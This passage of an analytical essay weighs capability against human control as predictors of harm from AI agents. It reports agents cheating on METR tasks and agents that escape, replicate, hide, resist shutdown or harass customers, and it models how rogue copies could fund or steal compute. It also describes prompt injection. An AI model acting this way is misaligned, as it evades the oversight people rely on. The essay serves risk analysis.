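The ratio of mean losses is far larger. A strong agent causes about $54,800 in losses a year on average, about a thousand times the $55 or so that a weak one causes. Strong agents make up a tenth of the population and cause 99% of the losses.

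Most of that difference comes from the loss column, where an incident involving a strong agent causes a hundred times as much loss as one involving a weak agent. If every incident caused the same loss, a strong agent would cause about ten times as much loss as a weak one, and an uncontrolled agent would still cause about ten times as much as a controlled one. The two properties would then predict harm about equally well by this measure. The example favours means only because it assumes that means greatly affect the size of a loss, and only evidence about real agents could justify that assumption.

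The example also assumes that control does not shorten incidents, although reducing t is its main effect. If operators stopped their agents after one hour instead of ten, losses from controlled agents would fall from $49.9 million to $5 million. Controlled agents would then cause half of all losses instead of 91%, and an uncontrolled agent would be a hundred times as costly as a controlled one.

Multiplying averages understates the expected loss for a population like this one, because the agents most likely to have an incident also tend to cause the largest losses. The average chance of an incident is about 0.21%, and the average agent would cause a loss of about $543,000 if it had one. Multiplying these gives about $1,100 per agent, but the true expected loss is about $5,500. Nagaraj and Lee describe the same problem within a single agent. One attack can make the agent act harmfully, suppress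 the signs that would reveal it, and widen the agent's access, so all the terms rise together. In their simulation, which also uses illustrative numbers, the true expected loss was 2.1 times the product of the averages.

### Total harm and risk per agent

The share of losses that a group causes and its average loss per agent are useful for different decisions. A government that wants to reduce the national total needs to know which group causes most of the losses, which in the example is strong agents that somebody controls. An insurer pricing a policy for one agent needs the average for agents like it. The insurer should charge far more for a strong agent if nobody controls it, however few such agents there are.

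Suppose an inspector has time to examine only 100 of the 10,000 agents. The 100 uncontrolled agents account for 9% of expected losses, and 100 strong agents picked at random account for 10%, so knowing whether an agent is controlled is almost as useful as knowing whether it is strong. Using both is better, because the five strong uncontrolled agents and 95 of the strong controlled ones account for 18%.

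The result changes if the inspector has time for 995 agents. All the strong agents account for 99% of expected losses. There are only 100 uncontrolled agents, so an inspector who starts with those has to pick the other 895 at random from the controlled ones, and this group accounts for only 17%. Which property is the better guide therefore depends partly on how many agents the inspector can examine.

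Rare agents also make past records misleading. Each of the five strong uncontrolled agents has an 80% chance of having no incident in a year, so if their incidents are independent, there is a 33% chance that none of the five has one. In such a year, the uncontrolled agents would appear to cost about $475 each, roughly a tenth of the expected cost of a controlled agent. An analyst with only that year's data could easily conclude that uncontrolled agents are safer.

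### Why neither cause has a fixed share

The geneticist Richard Lewontin argued in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (2006), first published in 1974, that when causes interact, nobody can say how much of the effect is due to each. If two people lay bricks for a wall, each one's contribution is the number of bricks they laid. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of brick doesn't show who contributed more. In the same way, nobody can divide a $5 million loss into the part due to the agent's means (its access) and the part due to the lack of control (the ten hours in which nobody stopped it).

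Researchers often ask instead how much of the variation within a population is associated with each cause. This question has an answer, but Lewontin pointed out that the answer depends on which combinations of causes are common. Geneticists who measure how much of the variation in height is associated with genes will get one result where everyone eats equally well and another where diets vary widely, even if genes and food affect height in the same way in both places.

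In the population of 10,000 agents, control status alone accounts for about 3% of the variance in expected loss, and means alone for about 37%. Most of the rest comes from the combination of the two, because the five agents that are both strong and uncontrolled have much higher expected losses than any others. Suppose the chances and losses in the table stay the same, but there are now 4,950 strong and 50 weak agents under control, and the same numbers not under control. Control status then accounts for about 98% of the variance and means for about 1%. The expected loss from a strong agent is still about 1,900 times that from a weak one on average, but so few agents are weak that this difference adds little to the variance.

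Whether control or capability better predicts harm can therefore change over time, even if agents of each kind stay just as dangerous. If nearly all agents became highly capable, capability would be less useful than control for distinguishing dangerous agents from safe ones. If every operator kept effective control, the reverse would be true.

Lewontin allowed one exception, for causes whose effects add together. If a fertiliser added the same height to every plant, its effect would not depend on which plants a farmer grew. Taking logarithms turns the product p × d × t into a sum, so a tenfold rise in any term adds the same amount to the logarithm of expected harm. Means and control would then have separate, stable effects if each always changed the product by the same factor. The invented example does not quite meet this condition, because losing control multiplies a weak agent's chance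 of an incident by ten and a strong agent's by twenty. Even with stable effects, each cause's share of the variation would depend on the mix of agents.

In *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance* (2006), the philosopher Robert Northcott accepts that one factor may account for more variation than another across a population, but argues that analysis of variance, the usual statistical technique, measures this poorly. In a later paper, he extends Lewontin's criticism and proposes an alternative measure.

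Lewontin mainly worried that people would use shares of variation to decide what is worth changing. Even if a trait is entirely heritable in a population, meaning that all differences in the trait go with genetic differences, a simple change in the environment may still alter it completely. Otherwise, he noted, nobody could treat inherited metabolic disorders.

Control status accounts for only 3% of the variance in the first population of AI agents, but it would be the same mistake to conclude that improving control would achieve little. "Controlled" covers everything from constant supervision to an occasional glance at the logs. If better supervision halved the chance of an incident among the 990 strong controlled agents, expected losses would fall by almost $25 million a year, or 45% of the total. Bringing all 100 uncontrolled agents under ordinary control would save less than $5 million.

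## The argument that means matter more than control

The invented population favoured means only by assumption. An argument about real agents reaches a similar conclusion from four premises:

1. An agent needs means to cause serious harm.
2. A controller may be malicious, careless or mistaken, so control does not guarantee restraint.
3. Agents under human control hold most of the computing power, money and access.
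4. Agents outside human control are short of all three, and they fall behind in capability.

Therefore, the argument concludes, an agent's means predict harm better than its control status does.

### Serious harm needs means

Premise 1 is true almost by definition, because means include reach, and an agent that cannot affect any system, account or person cannot hurt anyone. The premise would be false if "means" referred only to skill, because harm can occur without it. The hospital scheduling agent can harm patients with write access and a unit error. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) reports that NotPetya, a 2017 computer worm (a program that copies itself from one machine to another), had no intelligence and caused over $10 billion in damage.

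NotPetya also shows that a program can gain means while it runs, since each machine it infected helped it reach others. Premise 1 therefore applies to the means an agent has when it does the harm, which may be far greater than those an inspector could have found beforehand.

A condition that is necessary for harm may still be useless for predicting it. Every house fire needs oxygen, but oxygen doesn't help an insurer predict which houses will burn, because every house has it. Means are more useful for prediction because agents differ so much in them. An agent with free use of $5 million can spend 100,000 times as much as one with a $50 limit.

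### Controllers who do not restrain their agents

Criminals and governments already direct agents to do harm. *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) reports that in September 2026, researchers at Google and Anthropic described several new cases of hackers using groups of agents to automate attacks. Some of the hackers worked for states and others for money. Anthropic's head of threat intelligence said that in some cases, attackers who ran into the safeguards on its model Claude switched to open models. Switching to agents that would follow their orders gave the attackers more control and made other people less safe.

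Controllers can be careless, as when Amazon's coding agent deleted a live system despite having an owner and an authorised task. Mistaken controllers are harder to spot. An AI company may want a model that solves problems honestly but reward something else in training. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* explains that developers train models to be very aggressive about convincing people that they have solved a problem. METR found that agents routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tasks. The companies got behaviour they did not want even though they directed the training.

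Premise 2 is therefore well supported, but it is weaker than the claim that control makes no difference. Most operators lose money or face legal trouble if their agents do damage, so they have a reason to prevent it.

Suppose one controller in 1,000 is a criminal whose agent is certain to do harm within a year, and the other 999 each run an agent with a 0.1% chance of doing so. Controlled agents then have an average chance of about 0.2%, and the criminal's agent accounts for half of it. If uncontrolled agents have a 1% chance, they are about five times as likely to do harm as the average controlled agent. But the criminal's agent is a thousand times as likely to do harm as any other controlled agent. In this example, control status predicts harm only roughly, because it groups the criminal with the careful operators.

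### Who holds the compute, money and access

Most of the computing power used for AI has a known owner. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of it at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Most of the rest presumably belongs to other companies, governments and universities.

Cloud companies rent out much of their hardware and do not inspect everything their customers do with it, so a company can own chips without controlling the agents that run on them. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI finds that a lot of the world's AI compute is not being used by the top AI developers, although their share may grow much larger within a few years. An agent looking for machines to rent would therefore have many possible suppliers. The 71% figure is good evidence of nominal control over hardware but weaker evidence of effective control over agents.

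Money and access are harder to count, but they probably follow the same pattern. An agent usually gets its bank account or hospital login from an operator. It can also get money or access without an operator, through theft, gifts or cryptocurrency, as Terminal of Truths did when it received a wallet of tokens. These routes seem to supply far less than companies give their own agents, so premise 3 is probably true, at least for agents under nominal control.

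### Ngo's reply on self-replicating agents

Premise 4 comes from a debate about agents that escape. In 2024, some AI safety researchers called for more attention to autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA), an agent's ability to acquire resources, copy itself to other machines and overcome new obstacles without human help. They feared that agents with this ability would persist and grow until nobody could remove them. The AI researcher Richard Ngo replied that this threat was overrated, at least for AI systems no more than slightly better than humans.

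Ngo argued that escaped agents would have to operate on the fringes of society while people tried to find them and shut them down. To stay relevant, they would have to improve themselves as fast as the leading AI companies improved their models, with far less computing power. If they grew large enough to spend large sums of money, they would also have to fool the police and avoid general suspicion.

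Meanwhile, people would be deploying millions of other models on purpose. Some of these might be misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals their developers did not intend, and some would do very sensitive work, such as improving AI itself. Ngo found these models much more concerning than the escaped ones because they would have computing power and access from the start, while an escaped agent would have to struggle to get both.

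One objection was that an escaped agent good at hacking could steal the leading companies' progress instead of doing its own research. Another was that escaped agents could overtake the companies if governments ordered a slowdown, since the agents would ignore it. Ngo answered that governments able to agree on a large slowdown could probably also agree to restrict the agents' computing power. He also thought that the more work escaped agents did, the easier they would be to detect. He conceded that their crimes would be hard to stop, but thought it would be relatively easy to stop them from paying for computers.

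That last point is doubtful. Some companies rent out powerful computers with hardly any identity checks, and an agent could recruit people to buy chips in shops, so such agents might well be hard to eliminate. But even people who made this objection did not expect the agents to obtain as much computing power as a large company, and premise 4 requires only that they have less.

Ngo also pointed out that researchers had introduced ARA mainly as a benchmark, because it was easier to measure than other dangers and roughly correlated with them. An agent that can rent servers and copy itself has skills that would also be dangerous inside a company. The ability to escape is therefore a warning sign even in agents that never escape, which supports the view that capability predicts harm.

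Ngo's argument about scarce resources does not cover agents hidden on an AI company's own machines. The METR report that 80,000 Hours discusses examines whether AI systems could start such "rogue deployments", in which agents run without the company's permission. These agents would be outside effective control, but they could use some of the best hardware in the world without paying for it. Premise 4 is therefore much more plausible for agents that have left a company's machines than for agents hidden on them.

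### The economics of frontier hardware

A 2026 update of Ngo's argument adds the economics of hardware. The most capable models run efficiently only on specialised chips, which leading AI companies and their suppliers increasingly control. These chips are valuable, so their owners have good reason to guard them. If an agent openly took over a data centre, the owner could turn the machines off, reset them and start again. An agent might avoid this by secretly taking only 1% of the machines, but it would then have to hide from defenders with far greater resources.

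An agent that escaped with the parameters of a leading model would still be at a disadvantage. People would already have deployed millions of copies of the same model, many of them to protect computer systems. The escaped copy would be no more skilled than these and would have far less computing power to train a successor. The update forecasts that rogue agents will never hold more than 1% of the computing power used to run AI models.

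The author accepts that this could fail if AI companies neglect their own security. It could also fail if regulation kept them from deploying their best models, because defenders would then lose their main advantage.

An escaped agent that tried to earn money legally would also face competition. It would have to earn about $24,000 a month to keep one eight-chip machine running at the $33 an hour estimated earlier. A company could sell the same services using the same model and would probably pay less for its computers. Competition would tend to push the price of the work down towards the cost of the computing power, leaving the agent little or nothing to spend on growth. Crime might pay better, but the agent would be competing with criminals who run their own agents.

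### Stolen machines, small models and criminal hosts

These calculations assume that an agent pays for its computers, but it could steal them. Guan and colleagues built an experimental worm that used an AI model to choose its attacks and ran the model on the machines it had taken over. Each new infection therefore cost the attacker nothing. In 15 one-week tests on an isolated network of 33 machines, the worm copied itself to an average of 62% of the machines without human help.

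The result shows that an agent can obtain computing power without money, but not that it can keep that power. Guan and colleagues had given the machines common security weaknesses. They also deliberately left out features that would have helped the worm hide. The experiment therefore did not test whether the worm could survive once people were looking for it, which was Ngo's main point.

Defenders of the compute argument reply that the machines most worth stealing are the ones their owners watch most closely. A top chip that rents for $4 an hour earns about $96 a day, so its owner will probably notice if someone uses it without permission. The owner of a home computer with a decent graphics card may not notice for months, but such a machine can run only a much weaker model. An agent that relies on theft may therefore get many weak machines but few of the best ones.

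Poor hardware may be enough, because an agent does not have to match the best models to do damage. The model in the worm experiment was small enough to run on a single chip. Larger open-weight models can do more. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in which one of them, GLM 5.3, produced working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser for roughly $1,000 each. It worked from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users.

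The answer to this objection is that skill at hacking is relative to the target's defenses. If defenders use the best models to find and repair weaknesses, attacks that work today will stop working. But a repair protects only the people who install it. Guan and colleagues note that NotPetya and an earlier worm, WannaCry, caused disruption around the world even though a patch for the weakness they used had been available for months. The Firefox test also suggests that publishing a repair can show attackers where the weakness is.

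The two sides are partly talking about different harms. Ngo's argument is strong when the harm is an escaped agent overtaking the leading AI companies, because the agent would have to keep up with their best models. But to shut down a hospital, it would only have to beat that hospital's defences, which may be years out of date.

A third objection is that criminals might sell hosting to agents. Someone could put smuggled chips in a tunnel with a power supply and a slow internet connection, and accept payment in cryptocurrency. The police could not stop the agents there until they found the chips. This would weaken premise 4, but the agents would still have to pay the host, who could raise the price or shut off the chips. The host would have this power even if they didn't know what the agents were doing or want to restrain them.

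Security experts disagreed along similar lines in September 2026. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had warned that a swarm of agents could use a botnet, a network of hijacked machines, to take over the whole internet within six to twelve months. Sabin quotes Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, as saying that ordinary botnets cost little to run, while a swarm of AI agents needs models and computing power. Lee called this "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". A company that sells access to a model can cut the swarm off, and attackers who use an open model have to pay for the computers.

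The worm experiment suggests that theft could weaken control over an AI agent, though this has so far been shown only on a small test network. Jack Nelson, the security chief at the software company Ivanti, told Sabin that a swarm "does not need to be perfect to be dangerous". Both points may be right, since a swarm could cause serious disruption long before it could take over the internet.

### How far behind open-weight models are

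Premise 4 depends largely on how capable a model an escaped agent could run. Unless the agent steals a company's private model, it could probably run nothing better than the best open-weight model.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag by finding the first day on which a publicly available closed model scored as high on a general index of ability. On December 3, 2026, the leading open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The leading American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

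The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, and 93 days behind 29 days later. Raschka also notes that AI companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so open models may be further behind the best existing models.

Other measurements give longer lags. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its index of general ability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used METR's data to compare the length of the tasks that agents can complete. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated the lag in cybersecurity in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, as did Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

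| Estimate | Ability compared | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | General | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of agent tasks | 4.4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

The lag in cybersecurity matters most for an agent that has to steal the computers it runs on. AISI put the lag at 6 to 10 months for most of 2025 and has since lowered its estimate, but Barry's later estimate is at the top of AISI's range, so it is not clear that the lag is still shrinking.

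A few months can make a large difference when models improve quickly. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, as METR reported in November, a model three months behind the leader can handle tasks a little over half as long. If the leader's horizon is 27 hours, an open model's would be about 15 hours with a three-month lag and only 7 to 8.5 hours with a lag of six to seven months. This conversion is rough because the lags come from different tests, but even an agent with a 7-hour horizon can often do what takes a skilled person most of a working day.

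The open-weight lag undermines the second half of premise 4, the claim that agents outside control fall behind in capability. Ngo assumed that these agents would have to match the AI companies' research, but they can instead wait for others to release better open-weight models and download them. They would stay a few months behind, but the gap need not grow. However, the new model might not pursue the same goal as the old one.

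The first half of premise 4 is better supported, because a downloaded model still needs hardware. The best open models need large, expensive machines, as the costs of running Kimi K3 showed, and a model small enough for a single chip is much weaker. An agent with little computing power would therefore be much more than three months behind. Its main handicap would be a lack of chips, which would cause its lack of skill.

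Open weights also make premise 2 more important. AISI notes that developers cannot monitor or withdraw an open model after release, and that users can remove its safeguards. Open models can also be cheap to run. A long simulated attack on a company network cost AISI about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5. It would have cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far. The low cost and lack of developer control help a criminal with a rented machine at least as much as they help an escaped agent.

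### Whether the conclusion follows

Premise 1 holds if reach counts as part of an agent's means, and premise 2 holds as stated. Premise 3 is well supported for computing power and plausible for money and access. Premise 4 holds only in part. Agents outside control are probably short of good hardware, unless they are hidden inside a company that has plenty, but they won't necessarily keep falling further behind in skill.

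The conclusion would not follow even if all four premises were true. Premises 3 and 4 concern how means are divided between controlled and uncontrolled agents. If controlled agents have nearly all the means, they will probably cause most of the total harm, but we cannot infer from this how much harm to expect from a single agent. In the population of 10,000, controlled agents caused 91% of the losses, but the average uncontrolled agent caused ten times as much loss as the average controlled one.

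If every powerful agent were controlled and every uncontrolled agent were weak, control status would be a good predictor of harm. An inspector who learned that nobody controlled an agent could infer that it was weak and would probably do little harm. Control would then predict more harm, but only because controlled agents had greater means. To find out what control itself contributes, the inspector would have to compare agents that have the same means but differ in who can stop them. None of the four premises is about that comparison.

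The argument needs a fifth premise, that harm varies more with means than with control among existing agents. This is plausible, since budgets alone can differ by a factor of 100,000, but control can also make a large difference. An agent that does steady damage and is stopped after 30 days does 8,640 times as much damage as one stopped after five minutes. Means are likely to predict harm better than control does when the damage is immediate, as with an irreversible payment.

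Premises 3 and 4 give some reason to think that agents with great means and no controller are rare, but no reason to think that such an agent would be safe.

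## The argument that absence of control is a danger in itself

An agent that nobody controls may deserve concern even if it is weak today. Nobody can stop the harm it does, correct its mistakes or pay for its damage, and it may gain capabilities it lacks now. If it does, anyone who judged it only by what it can do today would underestimate the danger.

### Harm that nobody can end

Losing control of an agent lets harm continue for longer, which matters most when people are unsure how the agent will behave. If two agents perform equally well on a capability test, each might still have a 10% chance of a hidden fault that would cost $1 million a year. The first agent's operator would see the losses and switch it off after a year, so its expected cost is $100,000. Nobody can stop the second agent, and if it runs for ten years, its expected cost is $1 million.

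When people permanently lose control of an agent, they also can no longer act on what they learn about it. A careless operator who still has control can become more careful, or sell the agent to someone who is.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, cite irreversibility as a reason to regulate AI systems that could evolve. They invoke the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, replies that precaution can do harm too. He says a ban on Golden Rice, a genetically modified crop, led to tens of thousands of cases of stunted growth and blindness. But he notes that even a longstanding critic of the principle makes an exception for catastrophic and irreversible risks. The principle concerns how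 to act when harm is uncertain, so it gives no reason to think the harm more likely.

### Deterrence and liability

Punishment may not deter an agent. *Root Cause*, an essay on AI and cybercrime, states that "there is no cost you can extract from a large vector of numbers." Punishment can still deter people and companies that deal with an agent, such as a company that knowingly rents it a computer. This deterrence is weaker if the agent steals its computers or hides that it is an AI.

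There may also be nobody liable for the damage. If the dissolved firm's invoicing agent bills a customer twice, the customer has nobody to ask for a refund. This shifts the loss to the customer without making it larger. But the lack of liability can also make harm more likely. A company that expects to pay for its agent's mistakes has a reason to test and watch the agent, and nobody has that reason when the agent has no owner.

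However, liability does not always accompany control. Someone who deliberately releases an unstoppable agent may still be liable for what it does, if the police can find them. A criminal who fully controls a hacking agent may be anonymous or penniless, so the hospitals it attacks never recover their losses. Victims need to identify someone who can pay, whether or not that person can stop the agent.

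### Segerie's argument about agents that persist

An uncontrolled agent could also become more dangerous over time. Segerie (2024), in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, argued that this would happen once agents could copy themselves and adapt without human help. To spread to a rented computer, an agent would have to open an account with a cloud company, pay for the machine, install its parameters there and start the copy running. If the computer cost $1 an hour, the agent could keep it running by earning $1 an hour, and could spend anything it earned beyond that on more copies.

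The argument depends on escaped agents persisting. Segerie expected the number of copies to level off, so it does not require them to match the AI companies' computing power, which Ngo doubted they could do. If the model were open-weight or leaked, people could keep sharing its files and relaunch it after every shutdown. Copies could also lie dormant on home computers. Removing the agent from every large cloud company would not be enough, because one surviving copy could start the spread again.

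Copies that hide well or resist shutdown last longer and leave more successors, so natural selection makes their traits more common even if nobody designed the agents to preserve themselves. Segerie expected selection to act on goals too. A population that began with harmless instructions could come to pursue its own survival and eventually compete with people for energy and space.

Segerie put the chance of an irreversible process and a gradual loss of control at 60%, but only if agents reach "full adaptation", which includes the ability to hide successfully and resist shutdown. The figure is a personal judgement and does not include the chance that such agents will exist. If that chance were one in ten, the overall chance would be 6%. The condition also includes much of the conclusion, because an agent that can resist shutdown is already out of control. The 60% is therefore the chance that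 the problem would then spread from the agents to society as a whole. Segerie thought that early agents, with less ability to adapt, would probably be "very dumb" and that people could stop them if they caused enough disruption.

### A growth model with invented numbers

An invented example shows what an agent needs to persist. Each copy of the agent earns $1.20 an hour and costs $1 an hour to run. Setting up a new copy costs $500, for things like accounts and false identities. The copies pool their surplus and spend all of it on new copies.

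One copy saves 20 cents an hour, so it needs 2,500 hours, or about 104 days, to pay for another. The population doubles sooner than that, in about 72 days, because the new copies start saving too. If people also remove copies at a steady rate, then:

growth rate = (earnings − running cost) / setup cost − 1 / average survival time

The first part is $4.80 / $500, or 0.96% per day. If nobody removes any copies, the second part is zero, and one copy becomes 33 after a year and about 37,000 after three. If copies survive for 200 days on average, the population doubles every 151 days and reaches about 150 in three years. If they survive for an average of 104 days, each copy pays for one replacement and the population stays level. If they survive for an average of 60 days, the population halves every 98 days.

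| Change to the example | Surplus per hour | Doubling time if nobody removes copies | Average survival needed for growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.20 | 72 days | 104 days |
| Running cost rises to $1.10 | $0.10 | 144 days | 208 days |
| Setup cost rises to $1,000 | $0.20 | 144 days | 208 days |
| Earnings rise to $1.40 | $0.40 | 36 days | 52 days |
| Earnings rise to $3 | $2.00 | 7 days | 10 days |
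| Copies run on stolen computers at no cost | $1.20 | 12 days | 17 days |

Small changes in price matter because the surplus is the difference between two much larger amounts. A 10% rise in the price of computing halves the surplus. Identity checks that doubled the setup cost would slow growth just as much, and nobody would have to find any copies.

In this model, whether a population of copies grows depends on means and control together, that is, on how much the copies earn and how quickly the authorities remove them. Suppose the authorities remove copies after 60 days on average. Copies that earn $1.20 an hour die out, but copies that earn $1.40 double in number every 274 days. If the authorities cut the average to 50 days, those earning $1.40 die out as well.

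By the earlier estimates for Kimi K3, running a copy on a shared rented machine costs a little over $2 an hour, which is more than these copies earn. They could afford to run only through a hosting company, at roughly 25 to 76 cents an hour, which would make them easier to remove.

Earnings would probably fall as more copies offered the same services. If each doubling of the population cut earnings by one cent an hour, growth from a single copy would stop after 20 doublings, at about a million copies. If copies survived only 200 days on average, growth would stop at fewer than 800. Removing copies can therefore keep the population small even when it happens too slowly to eliminate them all.

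It is uncertain whether an agent could run such a business unaided. *On economics of A(S)I agents*, a 2026 forum post, points out that "Someone has to pay" for a dangerous agent's computing, and that agents become less reliable as their plans get longer. It forecast that month-long plans would first have a 50% chance of success in January 2029, assuming a time horizon of about five hours that doubled every seven months. METR's November figures, a 27-hour horizon that doubles every 3.6 months, bring the date forward to about August 2027. By the same formula, a model with a 27-hour horizon has about a 9% chance of completing a month-long plan.

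### Leaks from controlled agents

A population can last even if its members cannot replace themselves. If copies in the example survive for 60 days and careless operators release one new copy a day, the population settles at about 140.

Cadotte (2026), in *Evolutionary AI Control*, proves a more general result and illustrates it with a company that lets coding agents copy themselves to share large tasks. A small fraction of the copies start making more copies outside the permitted system. Monitoring removes these quickly enough that each leaves fewer than one successor on average, so every escaped line eventually dies out. The expected number of escaped copies can still grow without limit, because the permitted population keeps growing and producing new escaped lines.

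*Dynamical models of AI governability*, by the research group EleutherAI, models AI systems that help to develop later systems. Some of their work is "uncooperative", meaning it makes later systems harder to oversee and more likely to produce others like themselves. The paper leaves open whether uncooperative systems spread better than cooperative ones, and its central estimate gives neither an advantage. Uncooperative work still settles at about 25% of all AI labour in that estimate, because cooperative systems produce some of it by accident. The share stays small if only a fraction of misbehaviour spreads itself, and EleutherAI accepts that not all of it does today.

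In both models, the number of uncontrolled agents depends on what happens among the controlled ones. In the invented example, if operators released half as many copies, the escaped population would fall from about 140 to 70. To get the same result by removal alone, the authorities would have to find copies after 42 days on average instead of 60.

### Who controls reproduction

Selection among existing variants can change a population within a few years. Suppose 1% of the copies in the growth example hide well and survive for 150 days on average, while the rest survive for 90. The hiders multiply while the others decline, and after three years the hiders make up 57% of the population. No copy has changed its behaviour, so tests of individual copies would give the same results as before. Cadotte shows that selection can push a whole population past a safety limit in this way.

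The danger therefore depends largely on who decides which agents get copied. Müller and colleagues distinguish "breeder" scenarios from "ecosystem" ones in the paper that began their exchange with Boudry (abstract reprinted by The Living Library). Human breeders choose the traits they want and control reproduction. Müller and colleagues argue that when this control erodes, as it does in an ecosystem, selfish replication reliably produces cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems.

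The philosopher Boudry thinks AI is still fully domesticated. He argues that present systems have no drive to survive, although evolution in the wild could create one after millions of rounds of selection. At 104 days per generation, a million rounds would take about 285,000 years. But software may need far fewer rounds. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research says that AI systems will be able to pass on acquired traits and improve by design, without waiting for random mutations.

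Selection for survival may not make AI agents more harmful. Boudry points out that parasites almost never kill off their host populations and that viruses often become less lethal. Agents could also become less destructive if the authorities removed the most destructive ones first, because quieter ones would last longer, though these could still do harm that nobody noticed.

The two sides agree more about control than their exchange suggests. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry quotes his earlier paper with the philosopher Simon Friederich, in which they grant that superintelligent AIs reproducing without human supervision "could pose a grave danger to human societies". He also supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, but he disputes how close AI is to posing that danger.

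Control over reproduction is only one part of control status. A company could own an agent, set its tasks and read its logs, yet fail to stop it from copying itself.

### The rogue replication scenario

*AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* turns these concerns into a dated forecast. It is an alternative version of *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario about a race to build advanced AI. In it, a model that can copy itself across cloud computers without human control exists by early 2026. About six months later, someone openly releases a sufficiently capable model. Some people deploy it carelessly, and others set it loose deliberately, often with cryptocurrency to get it started. Governments respond too late to prevent the number of copies from growing exponentially, and shutting down most data centres would be too disruptive.

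The scenario has about 100,000 rogue copies in November 2026 and a million by around April 2027, which implies the population doubles every month and a half. The population cannot exceed a few million, because the stronger models need too much computing power. Governments also hunt down the most harmful copies, require cloud companies to check their customers' identities, and in many countries make it a crime to pay or help a rogue agent. Many copies get around these rules by hacking, or by persuading or paying people to help. Money would also be a constraint, since at $1 an hour each, a million copies would have to earn about $8.8 billion a year just to pay for their computing.

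In November 2026, 70% of these agents exist to make money, and most of those send some of it to the people or companies that launched them. Another 20% conduct cyberwarfare with state resources, 7% have miscellaneous goals, and 3% have destructive ones. The destructive group stays small partly because governments concentrate on removing it. Someone who knew only that an agent was rogue would therefore know little about its goals.

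Capability also matters more in this forecast than its title suggests. In *What if Agent-4 breaks out*, a preparatory post, the same author calls the early rogue agents "too dumb to be a major concern" and leaves most of the events of *AI 2027* unchanged until October 2027, when Agent-4, a far stronger OpenBrain model, escapes and changes the course of the story. The early agents and Agent-4 are all outside human control, so their different effects on the story come from their capabilities.

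The rogue population becomes more capable over time, though mostly not through its own research. In early 2027, people leak the parameters of Agent-2, an earlier OpenBrain model, and copies of it soon replace most of the rogue agents. An inspector who had measured the old agents' capabilities a few months earlier would have badly underestimated the new ones.

The scenario's dates now look too early, though the same events could still happen later. In November 2026, Cadotte still treated the deliberate release of self-replicating agents as a threat to prepare for, and considered it uncertain when autonomous evolution would occur.

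### Harm now and means later

When an agent can grow, knowing whether anyone controls it matters more for a long-range forecast than for a short-range one. If each copy in the growth example did $1 of damage a day and nobody removed any, the damage would come to about $3,400 in the first year and $3.7 million in the third. A forecaster could estimate next week's damage from the single copy's present means, but would have to know whether anyone was going to stop it to estimate the third year's. Segerie's argument gives a reason to expect greater means, and therefore greater harm, over that longer period, but it adds little to a forecast for next week.

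Controlled agents can multiply too. A company with profitable agents will buy more computing power to run more copies of them, probably faster than an escaped agent could. But the company can shut down the extra copies if they turn out to be harmful.

None of this applies to an agent with no tendency to grow. The closed shop's chatbot earns nothing, cannot rent a computer and has no instruction to copy itself, so its growth rate is zero however long people ignore it. The loss of control still does real but tiny harm, because nobody can correct the opening hours it gives out and nobody will compensate a customer who makes a wasted trip.

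An agent needs both the ability to copy itself and a tendency to do so. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without an explicit prompt, and others in which they broke into machines to do it, though they accept that evolution did not produce this behaviour. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, point out that earlier studies mainly told agents to replicate, which tests their ability to do so rather than their tendency. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to assess whether a system can evolve as well as how capable it is. This could distinguish the chatbot from an uncontrolled agent that had begun to copy itself, even if both had the same few dollars in their accounts.

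## Harmful agents that someone controls

In many well-documented cases of harm from an AI agent, someone owned the agent, set its task and could have switched it off. Some of these operators wanted the harm, while others did not know their agent could cause it.

Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, classify harm from agents by this difference in intent. A malicious operator deploys an agent in order to cause harm. A benign operator does not want the harm, though it may be just as severe and the operator may still be to blame. When the operator is benign, the failure can start in any of three places:

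- The agent: a company tells its agent to reduce cancellations, and the agent discovers that guilt-laden messages work and ends up harassing customers.
- The operator: somebody misconfigures an agent that monitors prices, and it sends another company's service millions of queries an hour.
- The environment: an agent reads a web page that contains hidden instructions and starts sending private data to an attacker.

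Chocron and colleagues sort malicious uses by target instead. An operator may attack computer systems, individuals, groups of people, shared resources such as open reference works, or other AI systems.

The taxonomy does not grade agents by capability or access, so it doesn't show how much either contributed to the harm. One way to find out is to ask whether the agent would have done less harm with less capability, less access, or a different controller.

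### The espionage campaign of 2025

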